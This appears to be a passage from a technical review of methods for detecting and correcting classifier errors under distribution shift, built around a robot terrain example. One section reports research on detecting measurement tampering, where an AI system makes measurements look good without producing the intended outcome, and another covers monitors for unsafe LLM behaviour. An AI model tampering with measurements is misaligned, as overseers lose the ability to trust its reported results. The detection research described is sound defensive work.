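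Some of these failures may be harmless for a user who only wants to catch wrong answers. Li and colleagues trained a language model on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. Their confidence-based detectors let through more than 95% of pairs from SNLI, another collection for the same task. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found that a different model trained on MNLI averaged 86.8% accuracy on SNLI. If the first model was similarly accurate, a detector that flagged every SNLI pair would mostly have flagged correct answers.

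Li and colleagues also tested popular remedies. *Outlier exposure*, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on a sample of strange inputs, improved detection on most of their tests. But it lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in changed conditions, the kind of input a robot most needs to handle. Adding an "anything else" category helped only when its training examples resembled the new inputs encountered later.

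Li and colleagues' argument about ensembles seems weaker for the near-to-far problem. An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task, and engineers treat differences between their answers as a sign of uncertainty. Li and colleagues argue that this signal fades as near data accumulate, because the data narrow down the possible models. They showed this with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. But near data constrain only the parts of a model that affect its answers on near inputs. In the linear model, with colour and flatness both recorded as ±1, the near labels fix a + b but leave a − b undetermined, however many cells the robot labels. A method that kept track of every model consistent with those labels would stay uncertain about grass and rocks. Real ensembles keep only a few models, which is a separate weakness.

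A later preprint, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), largely supports the critique. It examines a detector whose AUC on a set of documents was 0.326, well below chance. The test was faulty because the supposedly new category, memos, was part of the training data. Removing memos and retraining the network raised the AUC to 0.911, so at least some very low scores reflect badly built tests. In 19 correctly built settings, however, no unsupervised detector matched a method trained with labels for the new inputs, which reached an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00.

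A detector can still be useful as a second check. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that look for unsafe behaviour in conversations with AI systems. Adding unfamiliarity detectors raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45% for kinds of failure missing from the training data. Feng and colleagues held false alarms down on familiar safe conversations, but harmless unfamiliar ones can still trigger the detectors. The value of such a check therefore depends on the consequences of a false alarm. ALTER, which switches to LiDAR when images look too unfamiliar, would temporarily lose its long-range view.

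### Disagreement as evidence

Comparing two classifiers gives firmer evidence than measuring how strange an input looks. If they give different answers for the same cell, at least one of them is wrong. For any two rules g and h, therefore,

err(g, far) + err(h, far) ≥ Pr[g(x) ≠ h(x)], with x drawn from the far range.

The colour and shape rules differ on 20% of far cells, so their error rates there add up to at least 20%, and at least one of them must err on 10% or more. This bound holds without far labels or any assumption about how the ranges are related, but it doesn't show which rule is worse. The actual far error rates are 20% for the colour rule and zero for the shape rule.

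Disagreement between two rules also can't reveal mistakes that they share. With only two categories, the sum of the rules' error rates equals the rate of disagreement plus twice the share of cells that both get wrong. The colour rule and the rule "flat and brown" differ only on the rocks, which are 5% of far cells, and both misclassify the grass, which is 15%. Their error rates add up to 5% + 2 × 15% = 35%, but the disagreement establishes only that the sum is at least 5%.

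Models trained in the same way often share mistakes. Suppose an engineer trains ten copies of the linear model from random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. If colour and flatness are both recorded as ±1, each copy is equally likely to end up following colour or shape on the grass and rocks. The chance that all ten agree is only about 0.2%, so disagreement between the copies will almost certainly expose the problem. If colour is recorded as ±2, each copy has only about a one in 2,500 chance of following shape. All ten then agree more than 99% of the time and are wrong about all 200 cells. For this reason, some researchers train ensembles to disagree on far inputs while still fitting the near labels.

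### Estimating far accuracy from unlabelled data

An engineer might be able to decide whether to deploy a classifier at all from an estimate of its overall accuracy on far-range inputs, without knowing which answers are wrong.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). It uses a confidence score s(x), such as the largest softmax probability, and chooses a threshold t on labelled near inputs that the classifier did not train on:

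share of near inputs with s(x) < t = err(h, near)

estimated err(h, far) = share of far inputs with s(x) < t.

Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 near inputs wrong, and 50 of the 1,000 have a confidence below 70%. The threshold is then set at 70%, and if 120 of 1,000 far inputs fall below it, the estimated far error is 12%. The low-confidence inputs need not be the wrong ones. The method only assumes that the number of low-confidence inputs will still match the number of errors when the same threshold is used in the far range.

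Garg and colleagues reported that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and language tests. But ATC fails in the robot example. The model with colour recorded as ±2 makes no near errors, and all near cells have a confidence of 95%, so any threshold up to 95% satisfies the first equation. A threshold of 90% gives an estimated far error of 20%, which is correct, while a threshold of 80% gives zero. The model with flatness recorded as ±2 follows the shape rule and makes no far errors, but its confidences are the same, so ATC gives it the same estimates.

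Agreement between models offers a different route to an estimate. Earlier researchers had noticed that if they plotted many models' near accuracy against their far accuracy, the points often fell on a straight line. Drawing that line takes far labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree often follows nearly the same line, and agreement can be measured without labels. The two relationships are

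Φ⁻¹(far accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(near accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(far agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(near agreement) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve (95% becomes 1.645). The engineer estimates a and b from agreement, then uses them to convert near accuracy into far accuracy. The method Baek and colleagues recommend also uses each model's own agreement with the others.

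For images with artificial fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a model with 95% near accuracy, it gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which corresponds to a far accuracy of 88.3%. The accuracy line, fitted with far labels, gives 87.4%. The two lines differed more on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. For a model with 80% near accuracy, the agreement line gives a far accuracy of 60% and the accuracy line gives 71%.

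The table shows the average size of the error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, from Baek and colleagues' comparison.

| Far images | ATC | Agreement method |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of CIFAR-10 categories (CIFAR-10.1) | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| New photographs of ImageNet categories (ImageNetV2) | 1.14 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 1.78 | 1.45 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 1.53 | 1.30 |
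| Cell images (RxRx1) | 2.97 | 0.27 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 11.93 | 5.47 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 12.12 | 4.95 |

Both methods did well on the first five sets and much worse on the last two, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear linear trend. ATC also tended to fail for models with low far-range accuracy, the ones an engineer most needs to identify. Baek and colleagues describe their method as the best even where the linear trend breaks down, but on iWildCam, averaging the model's confidence gave a slightly smaller error of 4.46 points.

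An engineer can check whether agreement follows a line before relying on the estimate, and ATC has no comparable check. But the link between agreement and accuracy has only been observed, and no theorem guarantees that it will hold on a new shift. If most of the engineer's models follow the colour rule, they will agree on nearly all far cells, and this high agreement will suggest an accuracy above the true 80%.

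Garg and colleagues proved that every method of this kind has such a gap. Even someone who knew the labelled near distribution and the distribution of far inputs exactly could not determine an arbitrary classifier's far accuracy without assumptions that also determine the far labels. For example, suppose half the near cells are passable, and 90% of the passable cells and 30% of the impassable ones look smooth. A classifier calls smooth cells passable and the rest impassable, and 42% of far cells look smooth. Under covariate shift, cells that look the same are equally likely to be passable near and far, and the classifier's far error is 17.8%. Under *label shift*, passable cells are rarer far away but each class looks the same as it does nearby, and the far error is 26%. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases. Larger networks and more unlabelled data cannot remove this limit, because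 it is mathematical.

### An upper bound from a critic

For safety, an engineer may prefer a pessimistic figure to a good average estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compute one by training a second classifier, the critic c. The critic learns to agree with the original classifier h on near inputs and disagree with it on far ones. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

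err(h, far) ≤ err(h, near) + Pr_far[h(x) ≠ c(x)] − Pr_near[h(x) ≠ c(x)].

If the true labels took the critic's place, the right-hand side of the bound would equal the far error, because disagreement with the true labels is error. The bound therefore holds whenever disagreement with the critic rises at least as much from near to far as disagreement with the true labels does. This assumption replaces λ, the unobservable term in the domain-adaptation bound, but nobody can verify it without far labels either.

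For the colour rule, the critic that fits the near labels and disagrees most on far cells is the shape rule. The two rules agree on every near cell and differ on 20% of far ones, so the bound is 20%, which is correct. For the shape rule, the colour rule is the critic and the bound is again 20%, although the true error is zero. The bound depends heavily on which critics are available. If critics can use only the network's features, and the network has discarded flatness, no critic can separate rocks from flat brown ground, and the bound for the colour rule may wrongly be zero. If a critic can detect the blur of distant images, it can disagree with the rule on every far cell, and the bound is 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg reported that the assumption held almost without exception in their tests and that the bounds were tight enough to be informative.

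### Declining the disputed inputs

Selective classification lets the classifier decline some inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, showed how to choose those inputs using labelled near data and unlabelled far data. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It trains a classifier h on the near labels.
2. It searches a fixed set of rules for one that agrees with h on the near inputs but disagrees on as many far inputs as possible.
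3. It rejects every input on which h and that rule differ.
4. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs, and stops when no rule disagrees with h on more than a chosen fraction ε of the far inputs.

In the robot example, suppose h is the colour rule. The first search finds the shape rule, which differs from h on the 150 grass cells and 50 rocks, and Rejectron rejects all 200. On the remaining 800 cells, every rule that fits the near labels gives the same answer, so the algorithm stops. It has rejected no near cells, and it makes no errors on the far cells it accepts. It would have rejected the same 200 cells if h had been the shape rule.

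The proof depends on the true rule being in the set. The true rule fits the near labels, so if h still made errors on more than a fraction ε of the far inputs, the search would have found the true rule, or one that disagreed with h even more, and continued. If the true rule is not in the set, the guarantee fails. For example, if some flat brown ground far away is deep mud and every rule in the set treats flat brown ground as passable, Rejectron accepts the mud. A larger set of rules can help, but it also makes the algorithm reject more. With a set that includes "passable only if nearby", Rejectron would reject all the flat brown ground in the far range.

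Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee a low error rate on far inputs and a low rejection rate for *near* inputs. They can't guarantee that any fixed share of far inputs will be accepted, since the far range may consist entirely of grass and rocks. The far rejection rate is at most the near rejection rate plus the *total variation distance* between the two ranges. This distance is the largest difference between the probability of any set of inputs in one range and its probability in the other. Here it is 0.2, the share of far cells that are grass or rocks, and Rejectron rejects exactly that share.

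The guarantee takes a lot of data. With n labelled near inputs and n unlabelled far ones, the far error is at most 2ε* with probability 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the set of rules can label in every possible way. For linear rules with two features, d is 3. At 95% confidence, 1,000 inputs of each kind guarantee only that the far error is below about 95%, and 100,000 lower that bound to about 11%. A better proof might improve the constants, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some sets of rules the error can shrink only in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many labels, compared with roughly twice as many in ordinary learning.

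They also tested a simplified version of Rejectron on handwritten letters. The classifiers were trained on lower-case letters, and half the test letters were capitals. SelectiveNet, an existing method that doesn't use test inputs in training, rejected 46% of the test letters and misclassified under 1% of the rest. In a second test, the researchers found a misclassified example of each letter and added 3,000 almost identical copies of it. SelectiveNet misclassified all the copies because it couldn't detect that one odd-looking letter had become very common. The simplified Rejectron, which was trained to distinguish training letters from test letters, had low error in both tests while rejecting few ordinary letters.

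Other selective classifiers compare explanations for a single input. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses video to classify two artificial cells as connected or disconnected, and can abstain when the evidence doesn't clearly favour one answer. On 11 real cases, too few to estimate an error rate, it answered eight correctly and abstained on the other three. Those three included the only disconnected pair, which it misclassified when forced to answer.

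### Accepting or refusing the whole far range

Rejectron also has a computational problem, because its proof assumes a procedure that always finds the rule with the fewest errors, and for many sets of rules no fast procedure is known. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the task easier by letting the learner refuse the far range as a whole. The learner runs a test on the labelled near inputs and the unlabelled far ones. If the test passes, the learner must return a classifier with low far error. The test must pass if the near and far inputs have the same distribution, which prevents the learner from always refusing. They found fast algorithms for several standard kinds of rule, including linear ones, when the near inputs follow a simple distribution such as a Gaussian.

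In the robot example, a learner that had to guarantee an error below 10% would have to reject all 1,000 far cells, including the 800 that it could classify correctly. Early algorithms of this type could reject the whole set even after a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that accept moderate shifts, along with fast algorithms that reject individual inputs, as Rejectron does. These results also require simple near distributions. Camera images don't follow a Gaussian, so the results show what is possible in theory but don't provide a method that an engineer could use on a robot.

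### From one far range to another

When engineers lack labels for the shift they care about, they often test a method on a different shift for which they have labels. For instance, a team might test its robot on snow before sending it to a desert. Boglioni and colleagues examined whether success on one shifted test set predicts success on another. They trained two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on either SNLI or MNLI, using at most 128 examples. At intervals during training, they tested each model on the dataset it was trained on and on seven others.

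Scores on all the tests tend to rise as a model gets better at its training task, so a plain correlation between shifted scores would reveal little. Boglioni and colleagues therefore predicted each shifted score from the model's score on the familiar test and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If models with 90% on the familiar test typically get 70% on a shifted one, a model that gets 74% has a difference of +4 points. They then checked whether these differences were correlated between pairs of shifted tests.

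They found no consistent pattern. Some pairs of tests had a positive correlation and others a negative one, and the same pair could be positive for one model and negative for another. The correlations didn't strengthen with model size. The largest models trained on SNLI also show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives their accuracy at the point in training when they scored highest on the familiar test (guessing would score 50%):

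| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A team that tested only on SciTail would choose OPT, which does no better than guessing on PAWS. In robotics, V-STRONG similarly generalised well to the desert but less well to the grassy hills. It therefore makes sense to test on several shifts, chosen to break different regularities. For the robot, one test site might have green grass and another brown rocks, since a rule such as "flat or brown" gets the grass right and the rocks wrong.

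The language study covers a single task and models much smaller than today's largest. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't determine whether the models' pre-training data included some of the test sets, which could have raised scores on some tests and not others.

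## Correcting far-range errors with unlabelled data and a few checks

Engineers can correct far-range errors by training the classifier on unlabelled far inputs, but they also need other information that connects those inputs to the right answers. This may be unlabelled data from between the near and far ranges, a few trusted far labels, or knowledge of how a proxy's errors arise.

### Moving outward in small steps

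In self-training, a classifier labels new inputs with its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, and engineers train a new classifier on them. If the new inputs differ too much from the near ones, many pseudo-labels will be wrong. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied a version that approaches the far range in stages. A robot with trusted labels up to 12 metres could use it like this:

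1. Train a classifier on the trusted labels.
2. Use it to pseudo-label a band just beyond them, say from 12 to 20 metres.
3. Train a new classifier on that band.
4. Use the new classifier to pseudo-label the next band, and continue outward.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on classifying school yearbook portraits by gender. The labelled photos dated from 1905 to 1935 and the target photos from 1969 to 1973, with 14,000 unlabelled photos from the years between. In a second test, the labelled images were handwritten digits rotated by up to 5 degrees, and the target digits were rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The table shows accuracy on the target images.

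| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on target images only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The last two methods use the same unlabelled images, so the benefit comes from taking them in order.

### How errors build up

Kumar and colleagues proved a bound for linear classifiers with two categories. The classifier gives each input a score and predicts the category from the score's sign. They measured errors with the *ramp loss*, which is 0 for a correct answer with a score of at least 1 in size, 1 for a wrong answer, and between 0 and 1 for a correct answer with a weaker score. If the classifier's weights have a length of at most R, an input with zero loss has a *margin*, or distance from the boundary between the categories, of at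 least 1/R.

Let ρ be the greatest distance that any input has to move to turn one band's distribution into the next, with passable and impassable inputs matched separately. If ρ is smaller than the margin, then

loss of new classifier on next band ≤ [2 / (1 − ρR)] × loss of old classifier on current band + α* + sampling error,

where α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier can achieve on the next band. The reasoning is that an input safely inside its category stays there after a move shorter than the margin, so the old classifier still labels it correctly.

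The bound multiplies the old loss by at least 2 at every step, because the new classifier treats the old one's mistakes as correct labels. With β = 2/(1 − ρR) and plenty of unlabelled data, the bound after T steps is β^(T+1) times the starting loss. If the starting loss is 0.1% and each band moves the inputs by half the margin, so that β = 4, the bound is 1.6% after one step, 6.4% after two and 25.6% after three. After four steps it exceeds 100% and is no longer informative.

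Smaller steps reduce β, but a robot then needs more of them. If the inputs have to move 1.5 margins in total, the starting loss can grow by a factor of up to 512 with two steps, 256 with three, 336 with four and 544 with five, so three steps give the best guarantee.

The rapid growth that the proof allows can actually occur. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss after 2T steps is at least ½ × 2^T times the starting loss, until it reaches one half. Starting from 0.1%, it gets there within 20 steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. However, the loss stays at zero if it starts at zero, a perfect classifier exists for every band and data are unlimited. Kumar and colleagues also proved that gradual self-training can find the best classifier for the target if each category forms a round Gaussian cloud that moves slowly and the first classifier is close to the best one for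 the near range.

Self-training also needs something to make the new classifier differ from the old one, because a copy of the old classifier would fit its pseudo-labels perfectly. *Regularisation*, which restricts or disrupts training to discourage fragile solutions, pushes the new classifier towards a boundary with a wide margin in the new band. In a separate experiment on the rotated digits, gradual self-training scored 83.8% with regularisation and 45.8% without it. Using probabilities as pseudo-labels instead of definite answers also reduced accuracy, to 44.1%. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes the algorithm for a general loss and treats definite answers as an optional change to that loss, but these results suggest that using them can greatly improve accuracy.

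### A brown rock in the first band

The linear model from the robot example shows how one rock can cause errors in every later classifier. With colour recorded as ±2 and flatness as ±1, the model trained on the near labels gives a brown rock a score of 0.6 and so labels it passable.

The next model must give flat brown ground and the rock a score of +1, and green bush a score of −1. The only weights that do this are 0.5 for colour and 0 for flatness, so shape has no effect on the score.

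Self-training has also made the error harder to detect. On the confidence scale used earlier, the first model was 86% confident that the rock was passable and 95% confident about flat brown ground, so a threshold of 90% would have flagged the rock. The second model is 95% confident about both, so the same threshold flags neither. Self-training strengthens whichever rule the first model favours. If flatness were recorded as ±2 and colour as ±1, the first model would favour shape instead, and self-training would turn that preference into the pure shape rule.

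At each step, Kumar and colleagues discarded the 10% of images with the least confident pseudo-labels. The same rule would remove the rock if it were one of only a few disputed cells in the band. But if 20% of the cells were grass or rocks, as in the far range of the example, half of them would remain, and one is enough to produce the colour-only model.

The theorem does not cover this case because rocks are a new kind of impassable cell that appears all at once, rather than through small changes to bushes. Kumar and colleagues ran an experiment with the same difficulty. They made 20 intermediate sets by mixing almost upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, rather than by rotating the digits gradually. The share of rotated digits rose by 5 percentage points with each set, so each set resembled the one before it overall, but every rotated digit was still far from any upright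 one. Gradual self-training reached 33.5%, compared with 33.0% for self-training directly on the target.

Gradual self-training therefore suits changes that affect all inputs gradually, such as fading light. If the robot can drive into each band before moving on to the next, labels gathered on arrival are better than pseudo-labels, because they can correct the model if it has misclassified the rock.

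### Training rules to disagree

Another approach is to find several rules that fit the near labels and then check which one is right. The search resembles Rejectron's, but Rejectron rejects the inputs on which the rules disagree, while these methods use them to choose a rule.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis. It trains one network with two or more *heads*, which are separate output layers that share the rest of the network. The training loss has three parts:

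- each head's error on the near labels;
- the *mutual information* between the heads' answers on far inputs, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's;
- a penalty for giving an unexpected proportion of far inputs the same answer.

The second part encourages the heads to use different features. Lee and colleagues didn't simply maximise disagreement, because a head that always predicted the opposite label could use the same feature. The optional third part stops a head from labelling every far input passable. After training, a person labels the far inputs on which the heads differ most, and the engineer keeps the head that gets the most right.

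They tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their version, every labelled waterbird was on water and every labelled landbird was on land, so bird and background predicted the label equally well. The unlabelled images included all four combinations. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, while an ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8%. Using the extra labels to choose the better model in the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, because neither model had learned to recognise the birds properly.

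Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT, which trains the models one after another. The first model trains normally. The second has to fit the near labels too, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on far inputs. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to "passable", the penalty for one input is

−ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

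The expression in square brackets is the chance that the models disagree if each draws its answer independently from its own probabilities. Suppose the first model gives a rock a 95% chance of being passable. The penalty is 1.97 if the second model gives it a 90% chance, and 0.15 if the second gives it 10%.

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a setting almost identical to the robot example, where colour and shape predict the near labels equally well, the first model uses only colour, and none of the unlabelled inputs occur in the near range. The second model that minimises the D-BAT loss then uses only shape. The proof depends on the unlabelled data containing colour and shape in new combinations. If the far range contained only flat brown ground and green bush, D-BAT would find no useful disagreements.

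The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary model and of the better of two D-BAT models, when the unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images.

| Data | Ordinary model | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit joined to a picture of clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Digit joined to a picture of a vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% |
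| Household objects (Office-Home) | 50.4% | 51.1% |

In the first three sets, the simple feature always matched the labels in training, so ordinary training could fit the labels without learning the harder one. The gains on the natural images range from almost nothing to 13 points. The vehicle score fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabelled data joined the digits to pictures of animals and other objects instead of cars and trucks.

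Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT can also fail by learning a new shortcut when telling near inputs from far ones is easier than learning a different useful feature. A robot's second model, like the critic in Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound, could use the blur of distant images to disagree with the first on every far cell, without learning anything about shape.

Engineers can look for a second rule without any unlabelled far data. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) hides the parts of each training image that most influenced a trained model, then briefly trains the model again on what remains. Engineers can then accept an answer only when the original and retrained models agree. The method works best when the two rules rely on features in different parts of the image. For example, it can hide the background of a bird photo and leave the bird visible, but hiding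 a rock's brown pixels also hides its shape.

### How much should the rules disagree?

DivDis and D-BAT each find rules that differ from one another, but their losses also favour a particular amount of disagreement. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *mix rate* as the share of far inputs on which the intended rules differ. In the robot example, the mix rate is 20%.

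D-BAT's loss is lowest when the models disagree on every cell, a mix rate of 100%. DivDis's mutual information is zero when the models' predictions are statistically independent. The colour rule classifies 55% of the far cells as passable, and the shape rule 65%. Independent predictions at those rates would differ on 0.55 × 0.35 + 0.45 × 0.65 = 48.5% of cells. Both methods therefore penalise the correct pair of rules and may push the models to disagree about ordinary flat brown ground.

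ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, asks for disagreement on only some of the far inputs:

1. The engineer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, such as 10%.
2. Both heads train on the near labels.
3. The algorithm finds the far inputs on which the heads already seem most likely to disagree, up to the number set by the bound.
4. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those inputs and leaves the others alone.
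5. It chooses the inputs again as the heads change.

For two heads, the far part of the loss is

average of [ℓ(0, head 1) + ℓ(1, head 2)] over the chosen "0, 1" inputs + average of [ℓ(1, head 1) + ℓ(0, head 2)] over the chosen "1, 0" inputs,

where ℓ(0, head 1) is minus the logarithm of the probability that head 1 gives to category 0. The loss is zero for the correct pair of rules only if the algorithm doesn't ask for more disagreements of either kind than really exist.

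With 1,000 far cells and a lower bound of 10%, the standard version chooses 50 cells of each kind. There are exactly 50 rocks and more than enough grass, so the colour and shape rules have zero loss. With a bound of 20%, it would choose 100 of each, and 50 of the cells chosen as rocks would not be rocks. A second version of ACE avoids this by choosing the 200 most disputed cells regardless of which head predicts "passable". Neither version can safely use a bound above 20% here.

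Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets, varying the mix rate from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the mix rate was 10%. ACE with a bound of 50% did best at 50% and above, but did poorly at lower rates. DivDis's own results were best at around 50% and D-BAT's at 100%, as the theory predicts.

They also used the original Waterbirds, in which a few labelled birds appear on the "wrong" background. The table gives accuracy for the bird and for the background, the alternative rule the other head should learn.

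| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, 10% bound | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's clearest advantage is in learning the background rule. Its lead over DivDis in the worst combination is smaller than the variation between runs. D-BAT's 60.2% also varied widely and is far below the 88.7% Pagliardini and colleagues reported on Waterbirds, so the result probably depends heavily on setup and tuning.

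An engineer without far labels doesn't know the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several lower bounds and choosing the highest one that doesn't noticeably increase the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a weaker one on real ones. They used the correct answers to help choose the cutoff for "noticeably", so its reliability on a new problem is uncertain. They also acknowledge that the heads may still learn to disagree based on irrelevant features.

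### A trial on measurement tampering

An early test also applied ACE to *measurement tampering*, in which an AI system makes measurements look good without producing the outcome they are meant to show. The two competing rules are "the measurements look good" and "the outcome is good". They agree on trusted examples, where the measurements are accurate, but differ when the system has tampered with the measurements.

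Daniels and colleagues treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled and trained the heads to disagree in only one direction, the case where the measurements are good but the outcome is bad. They tested small language models on two benchmarks, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories. The best method, a classifier trained to recognise signs of tampering, had AUCs of 0.985 and 0.961 respectively. ACE's AUC was within 0.01 of that on the first benchmark, and ACE did much better than two simple baselines on the second. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE.

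The best method learns from cases where several measurements contradict one another, which can happen when tampering partly fails. ACE doesn't need such cases, so Daniels and colleagues suggest it could help against a system whose tampering never produces them. The same classifier scored 0.95 and 0.86 in earlier work on these benchmarks, so small differences between papers mean little.

### Choosing which far inputs to check

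In the robot example, the colour and shape rules disagree on grass and rock cells, so one trusted label on such a cell decides between them. An engineer who checks far cells at random needs five checks on average to find one of these cells, and has an 11% chance of finding none in ten. If the rules disagreed on only 1% of cells, random checking would take 100 checks on average, while checking a cell where they disagree would still take one.

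Experiments show a similar reduction in the number of labels needed. For images that joined a digit to a photograph, Lee and colleagues needed only one well-chosen label to pick the better head. On data where a misleading feature matched every training label, DivDis with four far labels outperformed two other methods that used 128. Sometimes a person can choose the right head without any far labels. When Lee and colleagues displayed which part of a training image each head relied on, a person who knew that the photograph mattered could choose correctly from that alone.

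If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, relying on a single label leads to the wrong rule 10% of the time. Using the majority of three labels with independent errors reduces this to 2.8%. DivDis normally used 16 labels.

Choosing among more candidate rules also takes more labels. Each yes-or-no label can at best eliminate half of the remaining rules, so telling apart the four rules that fit the robot's near labels can take two checks, one on grass and one on a rock. The earlier example had 1,024 kinds of cell, 100 of them labelled. There, 2⁹²⁴ rules fit, and telling them all apart takes 924 checks, one for every unlabelled kind. DivDis avoids this by considering only as many rules as it has heads, but the true rule may not be one of them.

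A test by Lee and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. They joined four small images into a collage, and any one of the four could determine the label. The columns show the best accuracy any head achieved for each possible rule. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Training | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Vehicles and other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis with two heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
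| DivDis with four heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Upper limit | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Even with one head for each of the four rules, DivDis barely learned the last rule. If the engineer wanted that rule, they could not select it from the four heads, however many labels they had.

The checks may not reveal the problem. When two rules disagree about whether a cell is passable, one must be right about that cell, so one rule will always seem better. For example, the colour rule and the rule "flat and brown" disagree only on rocks. An engineer who checks ten disputed cells will find that "flat and brown" is right on all ten, although it misclassifies all 150 grass cells.

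For this reason, some checks should be random. Twenty random far labels have a 96% chance of including at least one of those grass cells. Checks on disputed cells are better for choosing between known rules, while random checks can show that all the known rules are wrong.

### Trusting a proxy in some regions but not others

A proxy may work well on open ground and badly in a boulder field, so an engineer might want to estimate its accuracy separately in each. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduces Liger, a method that can do this without trusted labels. Liger combines several imperfect label sources, such as rules of thumb, existing models and crowd workers, each of which votes +1 or −1 or abstains.

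Liger divides the inputs into groups that look similar to a large pre-trained model. Within each group, it estimates a source's accuracy from how often it agrees with two others. For a source with accuracy q, let a = 2q − 1, so that a is 1 for perfect accuracy and 0 for guessing. For two sources that agree at rate g, let c = 2g − 1. If sources make their errors independently, c for any pair is the product of their two values of a. With three sources,

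size of a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃).

Suppose a robot uses camera colour, an aerial map and a thermal camera. On open ground, colour agrees with the map 74% of the time and with the thermal camera 66%, while the map and thermal camera agree 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a for colour is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, and its accuracy is 90%. Among boulders, if colour agrees with each of the others only half the time, its estimated accuracy is 50%, and the robot should ignore it there.

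The formula doesn't show whether a is positive or negative, so the engineer has to make an assumption about which sources do better than guessing. Liger also assumes that the proportion of each category in each group is known, and that labels and source accuracy vary little within a group. Smaller groups make the last assumption more plausible but leave less data for each estimate.

Liger also extends a source's votes to similar inputs on which the source abstained. These extended votes are proxy labels based on appearance, with the usual risks. Across six text and video tasks, Liger beat conventional methods for combining such sources by 14.1 points, and it did better when similar-looking inputs were more likely to share a label. The tasks did not include a separate far range with no trusted labels, so they don't show how well the method would extend a proxy beyond a sensor's reach.

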